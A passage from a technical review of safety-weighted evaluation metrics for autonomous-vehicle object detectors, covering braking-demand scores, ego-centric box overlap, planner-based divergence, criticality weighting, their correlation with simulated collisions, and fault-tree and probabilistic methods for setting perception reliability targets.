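| Sum of MDR (m/s²) | 7,550 | 8,247 | 9,766 |
| Phantom cars | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Critical phantoms | 4,816 | 3,468 | 454 |
| Sum of FSR (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |

BEVFusion has 92% less phantom braking than AB3DMOT but 29% more missed-object demand, a trade-off that a single score would hide. The table also shows that counting phantoms isn't enough, because CenterPoint produced more of them than AB3DMOT but caused a third less phantom braking.

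These results don't establish that BEVFusion is worse at finding dangerous objects. All three pipelines used a confidence threshold of 0.1, but their confidence values are not comparable, so the same threshold may exclude many more detections from one pipeline than from another. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The ranking also depends on the data. On Argoverse 2, the MDR sum for cars was 19,261 m/s² for BEVFusion and 21,214 m/s² for AB3DMOT, so BEVFusion did better on both kinds of error.

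The same MDR sum can come from many minor misses or a few serious ones. A hundred misses that each require very mild braking, at 1 m/s², add as much to the sum as ten that each require emergency braking at 10 m/s². The average MDR per missed car does little to separate these cases, because it varied only between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s² across all pipelines and both datasets.

Kaul and colleagues report that, overall, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. By their counts, the share was even higher for phantom cars on Argoverse 2, at about 99%. Most detection errors would therefore have required little of the vehicle, even when judged by a method that tends to exaggerate the danger.

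The exaggeration comes from the test for which objects could collide with the ego vehicle. The test assumes that every vehicle can accelerate sideways at up to 2 m/s² for five seconds. In that time a car could move ½ × 2 × 5² = 25 metres to either side, so the test can count two cars as able to collide even when they are about 50 metres apart sideways. It doesn't use lanes or road boundaries, and the braking formula then treats the object as if it were straight ahead. As a result, about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were off the ego vehicle's path, at a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres from it. Many may have been oncoming cars on the other side of the road.

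Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which projects each vehicle along one predicted path and checks whether the two boxes overlap. This reduced the number of critical missed cars and trucks on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47. The stricter test may overlook collisions that would happen if someone changed course, so 47 is not necessarily more accurate. But a count that can change by a factor of 60 cannot be used to estimate how often a detector endangers people. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to screen errors and find failures worth examining, and state that the metrics are not suitable for safety certification.

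### Covering the near side of an object

The effort metrics apply to objects that the detector missed or falsely reported. A detector can also find a real object but put its box in the wrong place. If a truck's rear end is 20 metres away, reporting it at 22 metres is usually more dangerous than reporting it at 18, because the planner will overestimate the available space. A plain measure of distance error gives both mistakes the same score.

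Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, address this problem with a metric called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). It requires the reported box to cover the whole object as seen from the ego vehicle, and to be no farther away than the object. The score is the product of two quantities:

- the share of the object's area in the image that the reported box covers
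- the ratio of true distance to reported distance, capped at 1 and averaged over the object's nearest point and its visible left and right corners (using the geometric mean)

If the box covers 90% of the truck and all three points are at 22 metres instead of 20, USC is 0.9 × 20/22 = 0.82. If the box covers the whole truck and the points are at 18 metres, USC is 1. An oversized box that starts well in front of the truck would also score 1, so a detector could get a perfect score while causing a lot of needless braking.

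Ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU) keeps the penalty for oversized boxes. It works like ordinary IoU, except that parts of the object closer to the ego vehicle carry more weight. A point at distance ρ has the weight (ρ_centre/ρ)^α, where ρ_centre is the distance to the object's centre and α controls how strongly the near side counts. The formula is

EC-IoU = weighted overlap / (weighted area of object + area of box − area of overlap)

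For a narrow object that extends from 8 to 12 metres ahead, with α = 2, a box of the same size has an EC-IoU of 0.66 if it is 1 metre too close and 0.54 if it is 1 metre too far away. Ordinary IoU is 0.60 in both cases.

In tests on nuScenes, BEVFusion and the camera-based PGD both did well on mAP and NDS but had lower USC scores than those results would suggest. However, USC penalised camera-based detectors as a group less than the standard measures of position did, because it tolerates boxes that are too large or too close.

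The effect was larger for cooperative detectors, which combine a vehicle's sensors with sensors at the roadside. Liao and colleagues tested them with TUMTraf, a dataset recorded at an intersection near Munich. They scored only objects visible from the ego vehicle, and matched boxes first by IoU and then by EC-IoU:

| Detector | mAP with IoU | mAP with EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle only, camera | 28.6% | 31.0% |
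| Vehicle only, lidar | 57.0% | 55.1% |
| Vehicle only, both | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| With roadside sensors, camera | 54.1% | 43.3% |
| With roadside sensors, lidar | 67.5% | 55.8% |
| With roadside sensors, both | 71.1% | 68.4% |

With lidar alone, roadside sensors added 10.5 points by the ordinary measure but only 0.7 points by EC-IoU, which gives more weight to the near side of an object. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to the cooperative detectors placing boxes slightly too far from the ego vehicle. Roadside sensors still improved the score in every comparison.

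Developers can also train with EC-IoU. PETR, another camera-based detector, reached an NDS of 52.5% after extra training with EC-IoU, compared with 52.1% after extra training on the ordinary objective. Liao and colleagues later used EC-IoU in SparseDrive, a model that also plans the vehicle's path.

The geometric metrics are easy to apply to an existing benchmark because they need only the boxes and the ego vehicle's position. But they ignore speed and direction, so a truck pulling away gets the same weight as one approaching. USC also covers only detections that match a labelled object. For this reason, Liao and colleagues average it with NDS. The combined score, NDS-USC, correlated more strongly with simulated collisions than NDS alone did. A missed pedestrian still affects NDS-USC only through NDS, so the penalty is the same however close the pedestrian was to the vehicle.

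### Comparing planned paths

Philion and colleagues measure how much the detector's errors change what a planner would do. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories of cars in nuScenes. Given a map and the objects around a car over the past two seconds, the network predicts where the car will drive over roughly the next four seconds. For each quarter-second step, it assigns a probability to every 0.3-metre square of ground around the car.

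To score a detector, they run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures the difference between the two predictions:

PKL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

The sum runs over all time steps and squares. Here p is the probability of a square given the true objects, and q is its probability given the detected objects. PKL is zero if the two predictions are identical, and lower values are better.

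A simplified example with one time step and two possible outcomes shows how PKL works. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. If failing to detect a parked car changes these to 85% and 15%, PKL is 0.01. If a falsely detected object in the lane changes them to 10% and 90%, PKL is 1.76.

PKL reflected distance and speed without a hand-written rule for either. When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the correct list, PKL was worse if the deleted vehicles were closer or faster. They also used PKL to rank the errors of a detector called MEGVII. The worst was a false detection directly in front of the ego vehicle, which made a truck ahead appear to be rolling backwards. In the scene with the best PKL, the detector reported several people who weren't there, but the ego vehicle was waiting at a light and its plan didn't change. Philion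 and colleagues note that an automated taxi might still need to detect people on the pavement correctly for other purposes, such as picking up passengers.

The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers chose the set that PKL, rather than NDS, rated as worse. PKL and NDS disagreed in all 75 scenes, so the 79% applies only to such cases. The errors were artificial, and some workers seem to have misunderstood the task, with one commenting that the car "runs into an object". NDS was also at a disadvantage because it is designed for a whole dataset and the researchers had to adapt it to short clips. The study is reasonable evidence that PKL matches common intuitions about danger better than NDS does, but the workers were judging short animations and nobody checked their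 answers against crashes.

PKL also depends on the quality of the planner. The square to which the network assigned the highest probability was correct 19% of the time and was on average 1.27 metres from the car's true position. A different planner might respond differently to the same error. PKL measures how much a plan changes, but not whether the change is dangerous. An unnecessary stop on an empty road can score worse than a small change of path that brings the car too close to a cyclist.

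### Criticality and severity scores

Ceccarelli and Montecchi's *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) introduced the object criticality model, which assigns weights by rule instead of using a planner. The model gives each object three scores between 0 and 1, based on its distance, whether it is on a collision course, and its time to collision. Each score is zero beyond a set limit, as *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains. The object's criticality is a weighted sum of the three scores. Precision and recall are then calculated by summing criticality instead of counting objects, so missing a car with a criticality of 0.9 lowers recall nine times as much as missing one with 0.1.

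In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared this model with PKL on 894 nuScenes samples. They combined the weighted precision and recall into one score and found a rank correlation of only 0.32 with PKL. The correlation rose to about 0.6 when they removed nearby detections from scenes with at most four cars. PKL was more sensitive to phantom detections, and the criticality model to missed ones. Because PKL combines both kinds of error in one number, an engineer cannot tell from it whether a detector is missing cars or reporting ones that aren't there.

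At one intersection, the two methods ranked two detectors in opposite orders. PointPillars reported two phantoms almost directly in front of the ego vehicle, so it scored well below a detector called SSN under the criticality model. Its PKL, however, was nearly perfect at 0.68, compared with 3.67 for SSN. When Rønnestad and colleagues deleted the car closest to the ego vehicle from SSN's output, SSN's PKL improved to 3.31 because the deletion happened to bring the planned path closer to the path for the true objects. This improvement does not show that the detector was safer without the car.

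Neither method considers how badly a collision would hurt someone. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying an object's criticality by the severity of a possible collision. For pedestrians, it estimates severity from the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age, using a statistical model of real accidents. The worst error counts 16 times and the next worst four times, so that even many correct detections cannot easily compensate for one dangerous miss. The metric also combines object detection with lane detection, because an undetected car matters more if the vehicle is likely to drift into that car's lane.

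In one scenario, the detector missed a single car approaching from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. EPSM's object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the cars got closer. This shows that the metric responds as intended, but Gamerdinger and colleagues tested it with simulated sensor errors in scenarios they chose because they end in a crash. They have not yet used it to compare real detectors, and they state that it cannot guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

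### Thresholds, matching rules and motion models

All of these metrics depend on chosen values, and a plausible change to one can move an error into another category. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the obstacle 30 metres away at 15 m/s requires braking at 4.4 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues class as critical. With a reaction time of 1 second, it requires 7.5 m/s², which falls in their most serious class. The road surface also matters. On ice, a car may be unable to brake at even 4 m/s², so an MDR that is only moderate on a dry road could make a collision unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) makes the assumed braking rate depend on the weather, which addresses this problem if the test data include reliable information about the road.

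Matching rules determine which errors receive a weight. Kaul and colleagues match boxes whose centres are within 2 metres of each other. If the detector reports a car 2.1 metres from its true position, the car counts as missed and the reported box counts as a phantom, and both may get high scores even though a planner could probably cope with the error. At 1.9 metres, MDR and FSR are both zero. They are also zero for an object that the detector puts in the right place with the wrong speed or class. In the Tempe crash, for example, the system tracked the pedestrian but never classified her correctly. If her box was within 2 metres of her position, MDR would have been zero despite this failure. PKL needs no matching rule because its planner receives the reported boxes directly, but it can reflect only errors that the planner takes into account.

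The metrics also require a prediction of how everyone will move. FSR assumes that phantoms keep a constant speed, and PKL assumes that other road users won't react to the ego vehicle over the few seconds it covers. These assumptions are least reliable for pedestrians, who can stop or turn within a step. EPSM treats a pedestrian as fully critical within a radius equal to the distance she would walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres at normal walking speed. The radius is therefore zero for someone standing at the kerb, although she may be about to cross. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a metric designed to account for this uncertainty.

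Finally, all of these calculations need ground truth, so engineers can only do them on labelled recordings. A car on the road cannot calculate the MDR of a pedestrian it has missed. Any mistakes in the labels also carry over into the weights.

Recordings can make an error look less serious than it would be in use. In one Argoverse 2 scene, BEVFusion had no matching detection for a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The MDR was 2.4 m/s², below the threshold for a critical error, because the recorded car slowed down and stopped behind the vehicle. A car that relied on BEVFusion might not have slowed down, and the braking demand would then have kept rising.

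## Whether perception scores predict driving outcomes

Metrics such as USC, which checks that a box covers the near side of an object, and PKL, which compares planned paths, are based on arguments about which errors should matter. Experiments are needed to show whether cars with better-scoring detectors crash less. Researchers put several detectors into the same driving system, one at a time, and leave the tracker, planner and controller unchanged. Each version drives the same routes, usually in a simulator. The researchers then calculate how closely the detectors' scores are related to their collision counts.

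Most of the studies use Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 or −1 if the pairs lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if they show no linear relation. Higher detection scores should go with fewer collisions, so r should be negative, but the detector studies below report it without the sign.

### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of whether 3D detection metrics predict driving outcomes, in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 models. They tested each model on 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator. A learned planner, PlanT, chose the path from the tracked boxes. It received lane positions and traffic-light states directly from the simulator,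 so mistakes about lanes or lights could not affect the comparison.

| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Average displacement of the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Displacement of the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

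The CARLA driving score multiplies the share of the route the car completes by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Like PKL, the two displacement metrics compare the plan based on the true objects with the plan based on the detected objects, but they measure the distance between the two paths.

An r of 0.903 means that average precision accounts for 82% of the variance in collision counts. This is strong evidence that standard detection scores are relevant to driving. The correlation is also useful in practice, because calculating the metrics takes about four minutes, while driving the 36 routes takes three days.

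Weighting objects by the inverse of their distance raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955, which would be expected if most collisions involve nearby road users. But the same weighting lowered the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that it favors detectors that make the car drive defensively, which prevents collisions but means the car completes less of the route.

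The planner-based metrics did worse, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. PKL was not one of these metrics, but like them, it does not measure whether a change of plan is dangerous.

Sixteen models are too few to rank the metrics with confidence. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.97 for average precision and 0.44 to 0.92 for average displacement. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because two snapshots of the same detector are not independent. The difference between NDS (0.907) and average precision (0.903) on collisions is negligible.

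Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores from the same drives in which the collisions happened, so the test data matched the conditions of use perfectly. A nuScenes score would probably predict collisions in another city less well, because the change in conditions would add further error.

### A closed-loop test of USC

In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested their own metric, USC, with a much simpler car. In the Prescan simulator, the car drives to a parking space while a pedestrian crosses its path, and it brakes fully if the detector reports an object within braking range. They ran twelve camera-based detectors 100 times each, varying the pedestrian, the timing and the light. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS, 0.814 for USC and 0.925 for NDS-USC, the average of NDS and USC.

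This supports NDS-USC, but ten of the twelve detectors were retrained versions of a single model, and five of those had a training objective that rewards boxes for enclosing the whole object. With twelve detectors, the confidence intervals are wide (0.21 to 0.91 for mAP, 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC). The collision rates are also noisy, since a rate of 10% measured in 100 runs has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

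Under the braking rule, false positives also do not raise the collision rate. A car whose detector constantly reported nonexistent objects would never hit the pedestrian, but it would never reach its parking space either, which the collision rate does not measure.

### Comparing detectors that are already good

The correlation between two metrics depends on how much the models being compared differ. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated PKL for all submissions to the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL and mAP had a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, which compares rankings instead of values) of 0.93 across all submissions, but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 45%.

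PKL is not a driving outcome, but a correlation with collisions would weaken for the same reason. Suppose the correlation across all detectors is r, and a developer considers a smaller group whose scores are spread only k times as widely. If the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation within the group is

r_group = r·k / √(1 − r² + r²·k²)

With r = 0.90 and k = 1/3, this gives 0.57. Schreier and colleagues deliberately included half-trained detectors to get a wider range of scores. The scores of two finished detectors that a manufacturer is choosing between differ much less, so a small difference in mAP or NDS is a weaker guide to driving outcomes.

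In a 2026 experiment, a driving model's collision rate improved while its NDS got worse. Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, which detects objects and plans a path in one network, with EC-IoU, the overlap measure that gives more weight to an object's near side. Averaged over ten training runs, NDS fell from 52.43% to 51.46%, and the collision rate fell by 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%.

The paper presents this as an improvement in system-level safety, but the collision rate is open-loop, which means that no car followed SparseDrive's planned paths, even in simulation. SparseDrive planned them for recorded nuScenes scenes, and a collision means that a planned path overlapped the recorded position of another road user.

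The number of collisions is also small. If the rate applies to all 6,019 labelled validation frames, it corresponds to six or seven colliding paths before the change and four or five after it. Averaging over ten training runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but all ten used the same recorded scenes, so a few difficult situations may determine the result. The experiment shows that planned paths can improve while NDS falls, but it is still unknown whether the retrained model would crash less on the road.

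### How small errors compound

If a planner steers one degree too far to the left at 15 m/s, the car drifts left at 26 centimetres per second. A 1.8-metre-wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after a little over three seconds. In an open-loop test, the camera is back in the middle of the lane in every recorded frame, so the test shows a series of one-degree errors but no lane departure.

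Drifting also brings the car into positions that are rare in the training data, where the software is more likely to make further mistakes. As an extreme case, suppose a planner gets one frame in 10,000 wrong while it is on course, and every frame wrong once it is off course. A three-minute route at ten frames per second has 1,800 frames. The planner would average 0.18 wrong frames per route in the open-loop test and about 150 in closed loop. If the error rate per frame is ε and the route has T frames, the open-loop figure is ε·T and the closed-loop figure is roughly ε·T²/2 as long as ε·T is small, so doubling the length of the route about quadruples the number of wrong frames in closed loop.

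Real systems recover from many perception errors, and continuing to drive can help them do so. A detector that misses a car at 80 metres may find it at 40, and the earlier miss is harmless if there is still room to brake. The effect of a perception error in closed loop therefore depends on whether the vehicle's response makes the next frame easier or harder to interpret.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives two reasons for disagreement besides compounding. Open-loop tests often penalise valid alternatives to what the human driver did, and other road users in a recording don't react. Closed-loop results have weaknesses too, because they depend on the simulator's physics and on the software that turns a path into steering and braking.

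### Scores for planned paths

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from two benchmarks. In NAVSIM, which is open-loop, a model plans one four-second path from real sensor data, and the other road users move as they did in the recording. Bench2Drive is closed-loop and consists of 220 short routes in CARLA.

The traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. For seven driving models, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the closed-loop driving score (p = 0.43). A useful error measure should correlate negatively with the driving score, but this correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance. Recalculating it from the seven pairs of values in the paper gives only about −0.14. Seven models are too few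 to rule out a relation, but these results don't justify choosing a planner by its displacement error.

NAVSIM's composite score does much better. Its formula is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC falls if the planned path causes a collision, DAC falls if it leaves the drivable area, TTC measures time to collision, C comfort and EP progress along the route. Eight models had results on both benchmarks:

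| Model | Collision term (NC) | Progress (EP) | Composite (PDMS) | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
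| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 for the composite, 0.83 for progress and only 0.45 for the collision term. Wang and colleagues correlated the collision term with a driving score that depends partly on how much of the route the car completes, so the low correlation does not show that open-loop collisions are a poor guide to closed-loop collisions. The collision term also varies little across the eight models, from 97.8 to 99.5. But the shortfall from 100 ranges from 0.5 to 2.2 points, and a fourfold difference would matter a great deal for safety.

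SafeDrive has the best collision term but ranks only fifth on the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also write that the scoring protocol behind these eight results reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so slowness may explain less of the gap than they suggest.

There is some evidence that the collision terms can be misleading. *iPad* (2025), which presents a driving model of the same name, compares 20 snapshots of it taken during training. Snapshots with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests that this is because recorded road users don't react to the car. The snapshots were probably quite similar, though, which makes any correlation among them less stable.

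The 0.90 correlation is uncertain because a single model's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs, more than the 2.3-point gap between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. Wang and colleagues also found that several simpler formulas, including the sum of DAC and EP, give exactly the same correlation. Eight models are too few to tell which formula is best.

### Models without a perception output

SparseDrive still produces a list of boxes that an evaluator can compare with labels. Some other end-to-end models turn camera images directly into a path or steering commands, without a list of objects from which to calculate mAP, NDS or USC. Even if such a model has an extra output for boxes, its planner may rely on internal features that the boxes don't capture, so the accuracy of the boxes may not reflect the quality of the path. The missing list also makes crashes harder to investigate. In Tempe,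 by contrast, investigators could establish when the system had detected Elaine Herzberg and how it had classified her.

Evaluators of such models must score the planned path or the steering commands instead. Displacement error is a poor measure of these too. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that a small network achieved state-of-the-art open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about other road users.

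In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) looked for a better measure by testing 82 variants of an end-to-end model on the same 36 CARLA routes that Schreier and colleagues used. Two metrics recommended in an earlier study, both of which count only large steering errors, had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. The earlier study's experiments used a simpler town and did not account for collisions.

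Their own metric gives more weight to errors that occur when the model is uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty u, they run the network several times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and calculate the variance of the outputs. They weight each error by u^γ, where γ controls how strongly uncertainty affects the weight. This raised the correlation to 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best existing metric. Estimating u from several separately trained networks raised it to 0.80.

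The idea is plausible because a model is likely to be uncertain in the rare situations where it fails. The metric also needs no labelled boxes. But it has several adjustable weights, so it needs testing on models that weren't used to choose them. It also gives little weight to errors that a model makes confidently. Aich and colleagues tried the metric on small robot vehicles, with mixed results. On longer outdoor routes, an unweighted error measure correlated better with the driving score than the metric did.

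### From ranking to risk

Each of the two detector studies used a single planner to turn detections into actions, and a different planner may be sensitive to different errors. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Check Your Blind Spots* by inserting hypothetical objects into a scene and checking whether the planned action changes. For a simple braking controller, the locations where an undetected object would change the action form a corridor ahead of the car. The corridor gets shorter once the car is slowing down and disappears when it is braking hard, because no stronger action is available. For other planners, these locations form different shapes. A metric that predicts collisions well with PlanT may therefore predict them less well with a planner that relies more on speed estimates or on objects in the next lane.

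The relation can also vary with conditions. Guo and colleagues found that the mAP of the lidar detector MEGVII fell from 53% overall to 37% at night, while its median PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. They suggest that planning may be easier at night because there are fewer road users. A correlation calculated over all conditions would not show this.

CARLA's simulated lidar and cameras may not reproduce the reflections, dirt and unusual objects that cause misses on real roads, so a detector's most dangerous failures may never occur in the test.

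Failures are far more frequent in these studies than on the road. The best model in the Bench2Drive comparison completed 70% of its short routes without an infraction, which means it failed on 30%. For comparison, Liao and colleagues use a historical average of 1.5 collisions per million vehicles entering an intersection with traffic lights. When a model fails as often as 30% of the time, most failures probably have common causes, which average precision measures fairly well. If developers remove those causes, the remaining collisions will come from rare situations that hardly affect average precision. Confirming how rare they are takes far more driving than any of these studies included.

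Even a perfect correlation would not give the collision rate on a real road. If every detector had twice as many collisions on the road as in the simulator, or a hundredth as many, the correlation would be the same.

Liao and colleagues nevertheless use a correlation to estimate how many collisions per year roadside sensors would prevent at an intersection. They start from 5.48 collisions per year and a gain of 7.5 points in mAP, with EC-IoU as the matching rule. Their formula is

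collisions prevented = r × (σ_collisions / σ_mAP) × gain in mAP

With r = 0.8, σ_collisions = √5.48 = 2.34 and σ_mAP = 5, the formula gives a reduction of 2.81 collisions, or about half. But σ_collisions should be the spread of collision rates between detectors, and 2.34 is the year-to-year variation expected from chance alone if the detector never changed. For an intersection with one collision per year, the same formula gives a reduction of 1.2 collisions per year from roadside sensors, which is more than the number that occur. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions, including a linear relation.

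## From perception errors to system failures: the operational metrics needed

A correlation with simulated crashes can help a developer choose between detectors, but a regulator can't use it to determine how often a vehicle will hurt people. For that, engineers must connect the rate of harm people will tolerate to the perception system's error rate. They can start from the tolerable rate and derive a target for perception, or start from measured errors and calculate the probability that the whole system fails. Both calculations need quantities that benchmarks rarely report.

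### Working down from a tolerable rate of harm

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) works through the downward calculation for a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle follows a route through a tank, inspects equipment such as pipes, and returns to a docking cage. A YOLOv3 neural network detects six kinds of object in the camera images, and the path planner relies on these detections. The researchers first listed what the vehicle must do: recognise every piece of equipment it has to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from the equipment, and dock safely.

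They then carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team of experts goes through each flow in a system and asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong or late. If the detector misclassifies an object and sends the path planner a wrong value, the vehicle may navigate erratically, come too close to the equipment, hit it or fail to inspect it. The team also lists possible remedies, such as acoustic guidance, or keeping as far away as possible when the classification is uncertain.

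Because a cause can have several consequences and a consequence can have several causes, the researchers trace each route from cause to consequence as a separate chain of events. One chain starts with a misclassified piece of equipment, passes through three intermediate events, and ends with the vehicle too close to the equipment.

A fault tree combines all the chains of events that end in the same failure. An OR gate shows that any one of several events is enough to cause the next, and an AND gate shows that all of them must happen together. If the events are independent and unlikely, their probabilities approximately add at an OR gate and multiply at an AND gate.

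Suppose the operator tolerates one loss of safe distance per 1,000 missions and assigns half of this allowance, 0.0005 per mission, to perception. Suppose also that acoustic guidance keeps the vehicle at a safe distance after 19 out of 20 dangerous classification errors. The classifier may then make 0.0005/0.05 = 0.01 dangerous errors per mission. If each mission includes ten pieces of equipment, the target is one dangerous error per 1,000 pieces. If acoustic guidance works in only 9 out of 10 cases, the classifier may make only half as many dangerous errors.

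The target at the top of the tree is the hardest to justify. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and US regulators require new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the underwater vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but they set no target because there is little data on how well people do this work. They urge the industry to collect it. For self-driving cars, they cite studies of targets that range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes every target further down the tree by a factor of 100.

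Dong and colleagues trained the detector in two ways. Adversarial training uses images that have small alterations designed to provoke errors. On test images, average precision was:

| Object | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| Floating ball | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Gas canister | 87.4% | 84.3% |
| Gas tank | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| Oil barrel | 84.3% | 83.0% |
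| Docking cage | 91.1% | 71.5% |
| Mean (mAP) | 91.7% | 85.4% |

None of these values can go into the fault tree, which requires the probability of a dangerous misclassification per object at the confidence threshold the vehicle uses. Average precision combines all thresholds. Dong and colleagues instead use the probability of misclassification per input (pmi). They restrict it to safety-relevant errors and count one image per object, taken when the object first comes into view, so they can treat the inputs as independent.

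Adversarial training lowered mAP by 6 points but improved the estimated pmi. A developer who chose by mAP would have picked the detector with the worse reliability estimate. However, an average pmi can hide a decline in one class, and average precision for the docking cage fell by 20 points. A failure to dock would need its own fault tree, with a separate target for recognising the cage.

The pmi also covers only classification. Dong and colleagues point out that the detector must locate each object, report it in time and keep track of it, but they leave the measures for these tasks to future work.

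### Working up from a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often a detector reported each class for objects of each true class. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) uses it to calculate the probability that a car meets a formal requirement. In the paper's example, a car approaches a crossing along a road divided into cells. If a pedestrian is waiting, the car may be in the last cell before the crossing only if it is stationary. If nobody is waiting, it must not stop there, and it must never stop in an earlier cell. The paper expresses these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true.

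At each step, the car receives a new detection, and the controller chooses a speed. The confusion matrix gives the probability of each possible detection, and therefore of each possible next position and speed. The car's approach is therefore a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A program called Storm then calculates the total probability of the paths that satisfy the requirement.

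Detection rates vary with distance, so the method uses a separate matrix for each 10-metre band. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* (2024) provides matrices for the lidar detector PointPillars on the nuScenes validation set:

| Distance | Labelled pedestrians | Reported as pedestrians | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 2,907 | 1,849 | 64% |
| 11–20 m | 8,222 | 5,443 | 66% |
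| 21–30 m | 6,887 | 4,290 | 62% |
| 31–40 m | 5,484 | 3,302 | 60% |

A simplified example shows how to calculate the probability of stopping from such rates. Suppose the controller makes one decision in each of the three farther bands, and the car stops in time if the detector reports the pedestrian at least twice. The probability of stopping is then 0.69 with the rates in the table and 0.9997 with a rate of 99% in each band.

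The matrix must also reflect the information the planner uses. If two pedestrians are waiting within 10 metres and the detector has an independent 0.64 probability of finding each, it finds both with probability 0.41 and at least one with probability 0.87. A planner that stops for any pedestrian needs only one detection, so the relevant probability is 0.87. Badithela and colleagues therefore replace the object classes in the matrix with statements the planner acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian".

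This can make the detector look too good. Lidar covers all directions, so detecting a pedestrian behind the car would make the statement true even if the detector missed the one in front. To prevent this, the thesis chapter also divides each distance band into segments about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car. Within 10 metres, when only pedestrians were present, the detector's output was correct for 373 of 520 whole bands (72%) but only 649 of 1,004 segments (65%). The segment figure is a better guide if the planner needs the pedestrian's location.

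The 2023 paper applied the method to a camera-based YOLOv3 detector that had not been trained on nuScenes. The detector found only 31 of the 152 labelled pedestrians within 10 metres, and the car had about a 20% probability of meeting its requirement at the lowest maximum speed. The paper used this detector to illustrate the method, so the result is weak evidence about commercial cars. In a separate test with randomly generated matrices, the probability was close to 100% when the detection rate for pedestrians exceeded 99%.

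A probability "close to 1" may still not be safe enough. In the simplified example, 0.9997 means one failed stop in about 3,400 encounters. According to the thesis chapter, such applications often call for failure probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion. To reach one in a million, the detector in the example would need a detection rate of 99.94% at each step, assuming misses are independent.

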